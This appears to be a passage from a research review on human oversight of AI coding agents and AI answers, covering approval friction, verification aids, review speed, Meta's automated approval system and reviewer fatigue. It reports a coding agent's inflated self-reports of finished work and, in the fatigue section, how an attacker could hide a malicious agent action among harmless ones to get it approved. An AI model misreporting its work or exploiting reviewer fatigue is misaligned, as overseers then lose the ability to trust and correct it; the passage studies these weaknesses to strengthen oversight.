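Some evidence from real work suggests that people accept friction when they can see what is at stake. The Gusto engineer turns off auto mode when working on live systems, including with Terraform, and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests, he reads the reviews before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

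Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, and three people are too few to show how common such habits are. We also don't know how many errors these habits catch. But all three people added the friction voluntarily, and only to a small part of their work, so they have little reason to bypass it.

Going back to manual approval can unexpectedly leave some commands unchecked. Anthropic says that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run almost anything, such as one allowing every Python command, but that these rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A user with such a rule who switches to manual approval to be more careful could therefore have Python commands run with neither a prompt nor a check by the classifier.

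## Does making checking easier work better than making acceptance harder?

Designers could make an AI's work easier to check instead of harder to accept, for example by showing the relevant sentence from a source beside each answer. People have little reason to switch off a feature that makes checking quicker.

Making checking easier can work well when people are shown something that settles whether the AI is right. In one set of experiments, people followed fewer of an AI's wrong answers to large mazes when they could see the route it had taken. But some aids only make an answer more convincing. In another experiment, people who read AI-written explanations caught about 40% of wrong answers, compared with about 74% for people who read the source document. The evidence is weaker for code, where splitting up changes and giving reviewers checklists haven't clearly helped them find more bugs.

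### Mazes with a visible route

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people rely on an AI too much when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. This is the same reasoning as in the cost-benefit inequality. They tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people, varying how hard the AI was to check and how much a right answer paid.

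Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Accepting the suggestion was equally easy for both groups.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often people followed wrong answers |
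|---|---|
| Drew the route on an easy maze | No detectable difference |
| Drew the route on a medium maze | No detectable difference |
| Drew the route on a hard maze | Less often |
| Wrote the route out in words instead of drawing it (medium and hard mazes) | More often |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer (hard mazes) | Less often |

The easy mazes were 10-by-10 grids, and solving one took little more effort than tracing the AI's route. The hard mazes were 50 by 50, so tracing the route saved a lot of work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't. This suggests that an aid has to make checking much easier before people change what they do.

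The written routes ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the drawn ones, but people had to map each word onto the maze. They followed wrong answers about as often as people who saw no route. Adding information to a screen therefore isn't enough to help people catch wrong answers if the information is hard to use.

The researchers also tried turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer, but the group was tiny and the colour practically marked the AI's mistake for them. A tool that could detect its own errors this reliably could correct them instead of marking them for the user.

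In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more when the maze was harder and when the route was drawn instead of written, as we would expect if they were weighing how much effort the route would save them.

These experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see when a line crosses a wall, whereas a real AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

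### Three ways to check an answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic task. They gave 162 online participants three news articles about threatened animals and 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from them, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false answer described a 35% rise in breeding success.

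Each person had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| All judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
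| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Confidence in own judgement (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The approximate figures follow from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.)

The people with AI explanations were the fastest and felt as sure as everyone else, but they caught only about half as many wrong answers. Their overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because they accepted nearly all the right answers. The drop in wrong answers caught was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy weren't.

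People who used the matching paragraphs took about 28% less time than people with the full article. They caught slightly more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they weren't clearly better at telling the two apart.

For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy didn't differ detectably between the aids. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with AI explanations. They were also slightly more accurate with the full article than with the three matching paragraphs, though that difference could be noise. Three paragraphs may leave out something a reader needs to judge a summary of the whole article.

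The experiment's design made the AI explanations especially misleading. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes produced an objection to a false answer instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants had good reason to believe what looked like a second opinion, and an AI that really checked the answers might have helped them. The researchers suggest trying explanations that give reasons both for and against an answer.

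The experiment also excluded results from people who appeared not to have used their aid. It therefore compares how well people check with each aid, but doesn't test whether a shorter aid would lead more people to check at all.

### Persuasive and checkable explanations

In the earlier example, a check finds half of the errors and saves $200 for each one it finds. If 5% of outputs are wrong, checking an output saves $5 on average, so someone for whom the check costs $8 will skip it. A link to the right line in a source might cut that cost to $2, which would make the check worthwhile. An explanation, however, can make people feel sure without helping them to be right.

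A fluent explanation might instead convince the same person that the chance of an error is only 1%, when it is still 5%. The check would then seem worth $1, and they would skip it even if it cost $2.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions with an AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached the answer, for example by listing the facts that influenced it most. That may be useful to someone trying to fix the AI, but it doesn't show a user whether the answer is right.

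Two of their examples use highlighted text as the explanation. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, which confirms the answer.

In the second, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will probably agree with the AI. To find the mistake, they would have to read the whole review.

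Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without the explanations. This pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves, after the results had been published. It would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations without knowing how each study turned out.

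If people can easily verify an AI's answers, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If this person could always tell when the AI is right, they could accept those answers, work out the rest alone, and would get 82% right overall.

Sometimes people can verify one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. A valid route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but an invalid route doesn't prove that there isn't one. People also need to know enough about a task to recognise a correct answer. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation is.

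### Evidence for a code change

An agent that finishes a coding task can describe its work in a persuasive way or a checkable one. "Fixed the login bug, and all tests pass" sounds reassuring but gives a reviewer nothing to check. It would be more useful to name a test that failed before the change and passes after it, and to link to the results. The reviewer could then run that test on both versions of the code.

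An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an evaluation of four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. The book recommends recording which version of the code each check covered, since the agent may have edited the code afterwards.

Tests are one-sided, like the maze routes. A valid test that fails shows that something is wrong, but one that passes shows only that the code works in the cases it covers. Reviewers would probably catch more bugs if descriptions were tied to tests, but that is an inference from experiments on other tasks.

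Pointing reviewers to the right lines doesn't necessarily speed up a review. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who received a complete list of the planted problems saved no time and were no more confident. The researchers suggest that the list showed people where the problems were without helping them understand the program.

Smaller changes should be easier to understand. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) had 28 developers and students review changes to a small arcade game. Half received one pull request that both reorganised the code and added a feature, and the other half received the same work split into two pull requests.

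People who reviewed the separate pull requests reported fewer problems that weren't real. But they didn't find detectably more bugs or understand the purpose of the changes any better. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Splitting a change also leaves reviewers with the same amount of code to read. Di Biase and colleagues cite a study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli that found people reviewed small changes better than long, complex ones. Agents that write less code might therefore help reviewers more than agents that split the same code into more pieces.

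### Checklists and guided reviews

A checklist could make checking easier by sparing reviewers from having to remember everything they should look for. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested this with 67 developers, who were each given three code changes to review. One group had no guidance, one had an ordinary checklist, and one had a guided checklist, in which the software took them through the review step by step and showed only the items relevant to the code they were viewing.

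| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 23 | 15 |
| Bugs found | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Typical total time | 42 minutes | 46 minutes | 53 minutes |

The differences in bugs found weren't statistically significant. The guided checklist seemed to help with the shortest change, where people who used it found 20% of the bugs and people without guidance found 7%. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with one of the longer changes. But the researchers made many comparisons, so a few apparent benefits could easily be due to chance.

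Most participants rarely reviewed code, and they found so few bugs that the experiment had little chance of showing which method was best. Fixed steps may not suit skilled reviewers. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed experts reviewing real changes and found that they chose their strategies opportunistically.

Much simpler guidance had a large effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code with two planted security flaws. The code exposed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

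Without special instructions, 3% of reviewers found the first flaw and 21% found the second. When the researchers asked reviewers to focus on security, these figures rose to 46% and 61%. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, made no significant difference. Yet 32 of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist said it was helpful.

Asking people to focus on security gave them a kind of error to look for without making the code harder to approve. The dismissible warnings about chatbot manipulation in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment did much the same. But this works only if someone can guess what kind of error is likely, and it may draw attention away from other kinds. It also can't replace knowledge. Several people who had a checklist still missed the password flaw because they didn't know that MD5 was unsafe.

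### How the two approaches compare

The evidence for making checking easier is somewhat stronger than the evidence for adding friction. Vasconcelos and colleagues correctly predicted that a visible route would help in hard mazes but not in easy ones, and they replicated the benefit in hard mazes with new participants. Forcing steps have rarely shown a clear benefit outside the meal-photo experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations in that experiment did little because checking them took nearly as much effort as doing the task.

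Making checking easier has worked most clearly in a puzzle where every error was visible. In ordinary code review, there is no strong evidence that either easier checking or harder acceptance helps reviewers catch a larger share of the errors.

None of these studies properly compares making checking easier with making acceptance harder. We can't settle the question by comparing results across experiments, because their tasks, which involve mazes, meals and pull requests, differ in too many other ways.

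Two of the experiments on forcing steps come close to comparing the two approaches directly. Ashktorab and colleagues tested both having people write a reply first and showing them highlighted passages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested the same warnings with and without a required reply. Neither experiment found a clear difference between the two approaches, but both had few people in each group.

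The two approaches may work better together. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing steps could be more effective when the explanation is easy to verify, because thinking about it then takes less effort. Friction might also get people to look at evidence they would otherwise ignore. A link to a source only helps people who open it, whereas the route in the maze experiments was hard to miss because it was drawn on the maze people were trying to solve.

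## Which outputs should a person review, and can review be fast without being shallow?

A reviewer can read only so much in a day, even with good evidence on the screen. Reviews can finish sooner without becoming shallower if the work spends less time waiting in a queue. In a randomised trial at Meta, code changes spent 11.6% less time in review, with no detectable change in how long reviewers looked at them. Reading faster is riskier because people who rush through code tend to find fewer faults.

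Saving people's attention for the riskiest work also makes sense, but nobody has shown that the rest is safe to leave unreviewed. Software at Meta has approved hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. These changes rarely cause trouble, but they might have caused even less if people had reviewed them.

### How fast people can read code

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which people review their own work and record how long it takes. Review speed affected how many defects they removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for each developer's ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code.

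At that speed, a 1,000-line pull request takes five hours to review, and the reviewer may still miss almost half of the defects.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews. They found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines or went faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all, according to the article.

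Smart Bear, which sold the software that Cisco used for these reviews, ran the study and drew the conclusions. It also counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it couldn't calculate what share they caught. Slow reviews may have found more defects per line partly because the code was worse. According to the article, reviewers typically found about 15 defects an hour, or one every four minutes. If finding and writing up each defect takes that long, code with more defects will take longer to review, however carefully people read.

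Kemerer and Paulk's adjustments make their study more convincing, but it covered people checking their own programs. Both studies also predate AI-written code, which may contain different kinds of mistakes. The general warning about speed probably still applies, but 200 lines an hour isn't a reliable limit for every reviewer and every kind of code.

In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these cases. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked beyond them. An AI agent's notes may not have the same benefit, since an agent can describe its code without rechecking it.

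### Waiting time and looking time

Suppose a programmer opens a pull request at 9 a.m., and a colleague starts reviewing it at 3 p.m. and approves it 20 minutes later. Almost all of the delay is waiting time. If the colleague started at 10 a.m., the programmer would get an answer five hours sooner, and the review could be just as thorough.

Meta used this distinction when it tried to speed up code review. In early 2021, the typical change waited only a few hours, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day longer. Engineers whose slowest reviews took longest were the least satisfied. Meta set out to reduce this wait, which it calls "Time In Review", but worried that doing so would encourage rubber-stamping. So it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which should fall if they started rubber-stamping.

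One new tool sent reminders to the people most likely to review a neglected change. Average time in review fell by 7%, and the share of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12%. Another tool offered reviewers a new change as soon as they finished the last one. Daily review actions, such as comments and approvals, rose by 17%. In its account, Meta doesn't report how Eyeball Time changed in either case. This matters especially for the second tool, because more approvals per day could mean less care over each.

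*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence from a trial with about 12,500 programmers. Programmers at Meta sometimes ask a whole team to review a change, and each member may assume that someone else will do it. For a randomly chosen half of the programmers, software also assigned each of these changes to one suitable person. Their changes spent 11.6% less time in review, while the time reviewers spent looking at them didn't change detectably. Reviews of changes that already had a named reviewer didn't get slower.

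The time a reviewer spends looking at code is a better guard against rubber-stamping than the hours between opening and approval, which was all that *Habituation at the Gate* could measure. But the software records time on the review page, which doesn't show whether the reviewer is studying the code. The trial also didn't count missed errors.

A company worried about shallow review should track Eyeball Time per line as well as per change, because changes can get longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average human-written change at Meta roughly doubled in length over a year. If reviewers kept spending 20 minutes on each change, Eyeball Time would stay steady while the time per line fell by about half.

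### When asking more often catches less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves an AI agent's actions and tires as the requests add up. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the request's place in the sequence and C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the 50th. It stays at 20% from the 65th request onward.

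Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a classifier selects which ones to show the person. The 30 actions it ranks as riskiest include 9 of the dangerous ones. The numbers of dangerous actions are invented, and the catch rates come from Turan's formula, assuming that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the requests.

| Actions the person sees | Dangerous actions among them | Average catch rate | Dangerous actions caught |
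|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Riskiest 30 | 9 | 99% | 8.9 |
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

A reviewer catches far fewer dangerous actions when shown every action than when shown only the 30 riskiest, because reviewing everything exhausts them before many of the dangerous ones appear.

This result depends on the classifier. If it picked 30 actions at random, they would include only about three dangerous ones, and the person would do better to see all 100. If the person could see the riskiest 30 first and the other 70 afterwards, they would catch about 9.3 dangerous actions. A reviewer can sort a queue of finished pull requests this way, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer before it can take its next step.

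Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, using risk scores from an AI model. With a capacity of 25, the best policy referred 64% of actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the agent asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the agent asks for approval of only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the person starts to miss anything.

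Turan didn't test any people. Turan's model assumes that reviewers tire in this way, and the finding that too many requests can reduce safety follows from that assumption. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but even early on they refused only about 17%.

### Reminders that doctors ignore

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at work in a network of clinics in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, their software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine.

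Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per clinician made no detectable difference.

Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance after launch. That counts against simple habituation, though they cite another study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

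These results suggest that people lose patience with requests that contain nothing new. In Turan's model, every request is equally tiring, but removing repeats might help more than limiting the total number of requests. A coding agent, for example, could ask once about a group of identical file edits instead of asking 20 times.

But the study was observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Accepting a reminder also isn't always right. A doctor who dismisses a repeated vaccine reminder may know that the patient has already refused the vaccine.

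### How Meta decides what people needn't review

Meta used to say that a person must review every code change "without exception". It now uses a system called RADAR to approve some changes automatically, because programmers with AI tools were producing more code than their colleagues could review promptly. Adams and colleagues describe how it works:

1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code and code subject to financial reporting rules, among other things. Meta's AI coding agent works from prewritten instructions for particular jobs, and RADAR accepts its changes only if those instructions have a good record. They must have caused no production incidents, or failures in live systems, in the previous 60 days, and people must rarely have rejected or undone the resulting changes.
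2. A model gives the change a risk score, based on how likely it is to cause an incident. The agent's changes generally have to be among the safest 50% if their instructions are on an approved list, and the safest 20% if not. Human-written changes normally have to be among the safest 5%.
3. A language model reads the code. It has to classify every edit as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, security hole or other risk disqualifies the change.
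4. If the change passes, RADAR approves it. Automated changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. The author of a human-written change can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the change meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. Some automated changes skip the risk score and the AI review because they follow a fixed rule that people have already vetted, such as replacing one function name with another. Parts of the company can also set their own limits. One part relies on the AI reviewer for automated changes and effectively ignores their risk scores.

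RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed were undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

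### Why RADAR's record doesn't show that skipping review is harmless

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so we would expect them to cause fewer incidents than other changes whether or not a person reviewed them. Suppose low-risk changes cause 1 incident per 10,000 when people review them and 2 when they don't, while all other changes cause 100 per 10,000. The unreviewed changes would then have one-fiftieth the incident rate of the others, as Meta reports, even though skipping review had doubled their incidents.

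The reported rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. People may have reviewed some of those, and any that never merged couldn't have caused an incident.

Meta once raised a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say this didn't make the system less safe, but they give only a combined incident rate for all the changes, not separate rates from before and after the switch.

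The paper's one piece of more direct evidence is that experts examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the faults. That is reassuring, but it's hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed, and the experts were assessing their own company's system.

A randomised trial would settle the question. Meta could send a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers as well, then compare incidents between the two halves. At the invented rates above, the trial would need about 235,000 changes in each half to reliably detect the doubling. Reviewing one half at five minutes per change would take nearly 20,000 hours. Meta could run a smaller trial if it counted undone changes instead of incidents, since they are presumably more common.

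Even if the trial found a small increase in incidents, RADAR could be worthwhile if reviewers used the time it saved to catch more serious faults elsewhere. Adams and colleagues hope for this but don't measure it.

### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta has better evidence about what happens when it adds review. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a five-week trial in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. It covered 15,794 changes that the risk model placed in the riskiest 5%. Half got the usual review, and software assigned the other half an additional reviewer with relevant experience. If a change was still high-risk and its author tried to merge it without an expert's approval, they saw a message requesting a reason and could then go ahead.

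| | Effect of the extra review |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version was no longer high-risk | +9.6% |
| Comments | +6.2% |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +1.0% |
| Time from opening to finishing a change | +0.5% |

This adds friction to only a few changes and barely slows them down. It also seems to have been useful, since people commented and revised more. It may work better than a prompt before every command because it appears only when there is a reason for concern and brings in someone who knows the code.

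Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report whether the trial prevented any incidents, though. Code authors could avoid the extra review by getting their risk score below the limit, so some may have changed whatever raised the score without making the code safer. Looking time rose by only 1% despite the additional reviewer, which suggests that most changes didn't get a full second reading.

Selecting changes for review by risk also misses some dangerous ones. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes.

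### Whether Amazon brought back human sign-off

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon was adding human approval after AI-related failures. Amazon denies it.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week, one lasting six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times then obtained internal documents about a meeting on the problems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the newspaper's story, says a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. An email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

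*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune they don't need this approval. In its own statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that AI-written code caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also saw two versions of the meeting document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or the email may have described something narrower than the reports suggested. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, or that Amazon ever enforced such a rule.

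A similar dispute had followed a disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, not its AI coding tool, according to GeekWire. The blog Last Week in AWS says the proposed remedy was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, and points out that Amazon had been laying off the people who would have to do the reviews.

Senior sign-off might not have prevented the one AI-related outage that Amazon acknowledges, because a rule about AI-written code wouldn't have covered an engineer acting on an AI's advice. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had told them the advice came from there. Requiring senior sign-off would also send many requests to a few people, who could become overloaded, as Turan's model predicts.

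### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can find out whether its reviewers still catch mistakes by planting some in their everyday work. Airports already do this with software that adds fake images of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. This measures how alert screeners are and gives them practice at finding something they almost never see. It might also make them expect threats more often, which could mean more needless bag searches. In the visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets had both effects.

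Mitchell and colleagues say that when a person overseeing AI agents misses an error, the response could be a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest watching for other warning signs, such as someone who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear a bad score may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of reading more carefully, or may reject anything doubtful. A company could reduce this risk by reporting results only for teams and by counting how often reviewers reject good work.

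Planted errors take up reviewers' time too, and someone has to write realistic ones. If one pull request in 50 is a test, reviewers spend about 2% of their review time on tests. A reviewer who gets one test a week would see about 50 in a year. If they caught half, the margin of error on their catch rate would be about 14 percentage points either way. A team of ten would see 50 tests in five weeks, enough to measure the team's catch rate with the same precision, which is another reason to measure teams.

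The company also has to make sure that a planted fault does no damage if the reviewer misses it. That was easy in Anthropic's test, where only the text on the screen was fake. Faults in code are harder to contain, because a colleague might build on the faulty version before anyone removes it. The testing software would have to block the merge and reveal the fault as soon as the reviewer approved the code.

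The same planted faults could test automatic approval. Meta could put copies of them through both RADAR and ordinary human review and compare the catch rates, without waiting for rare incidents. The faults would need to be in the kind of low-risk code that RADAR is allowed to approve, since people no longer have to read those changes.
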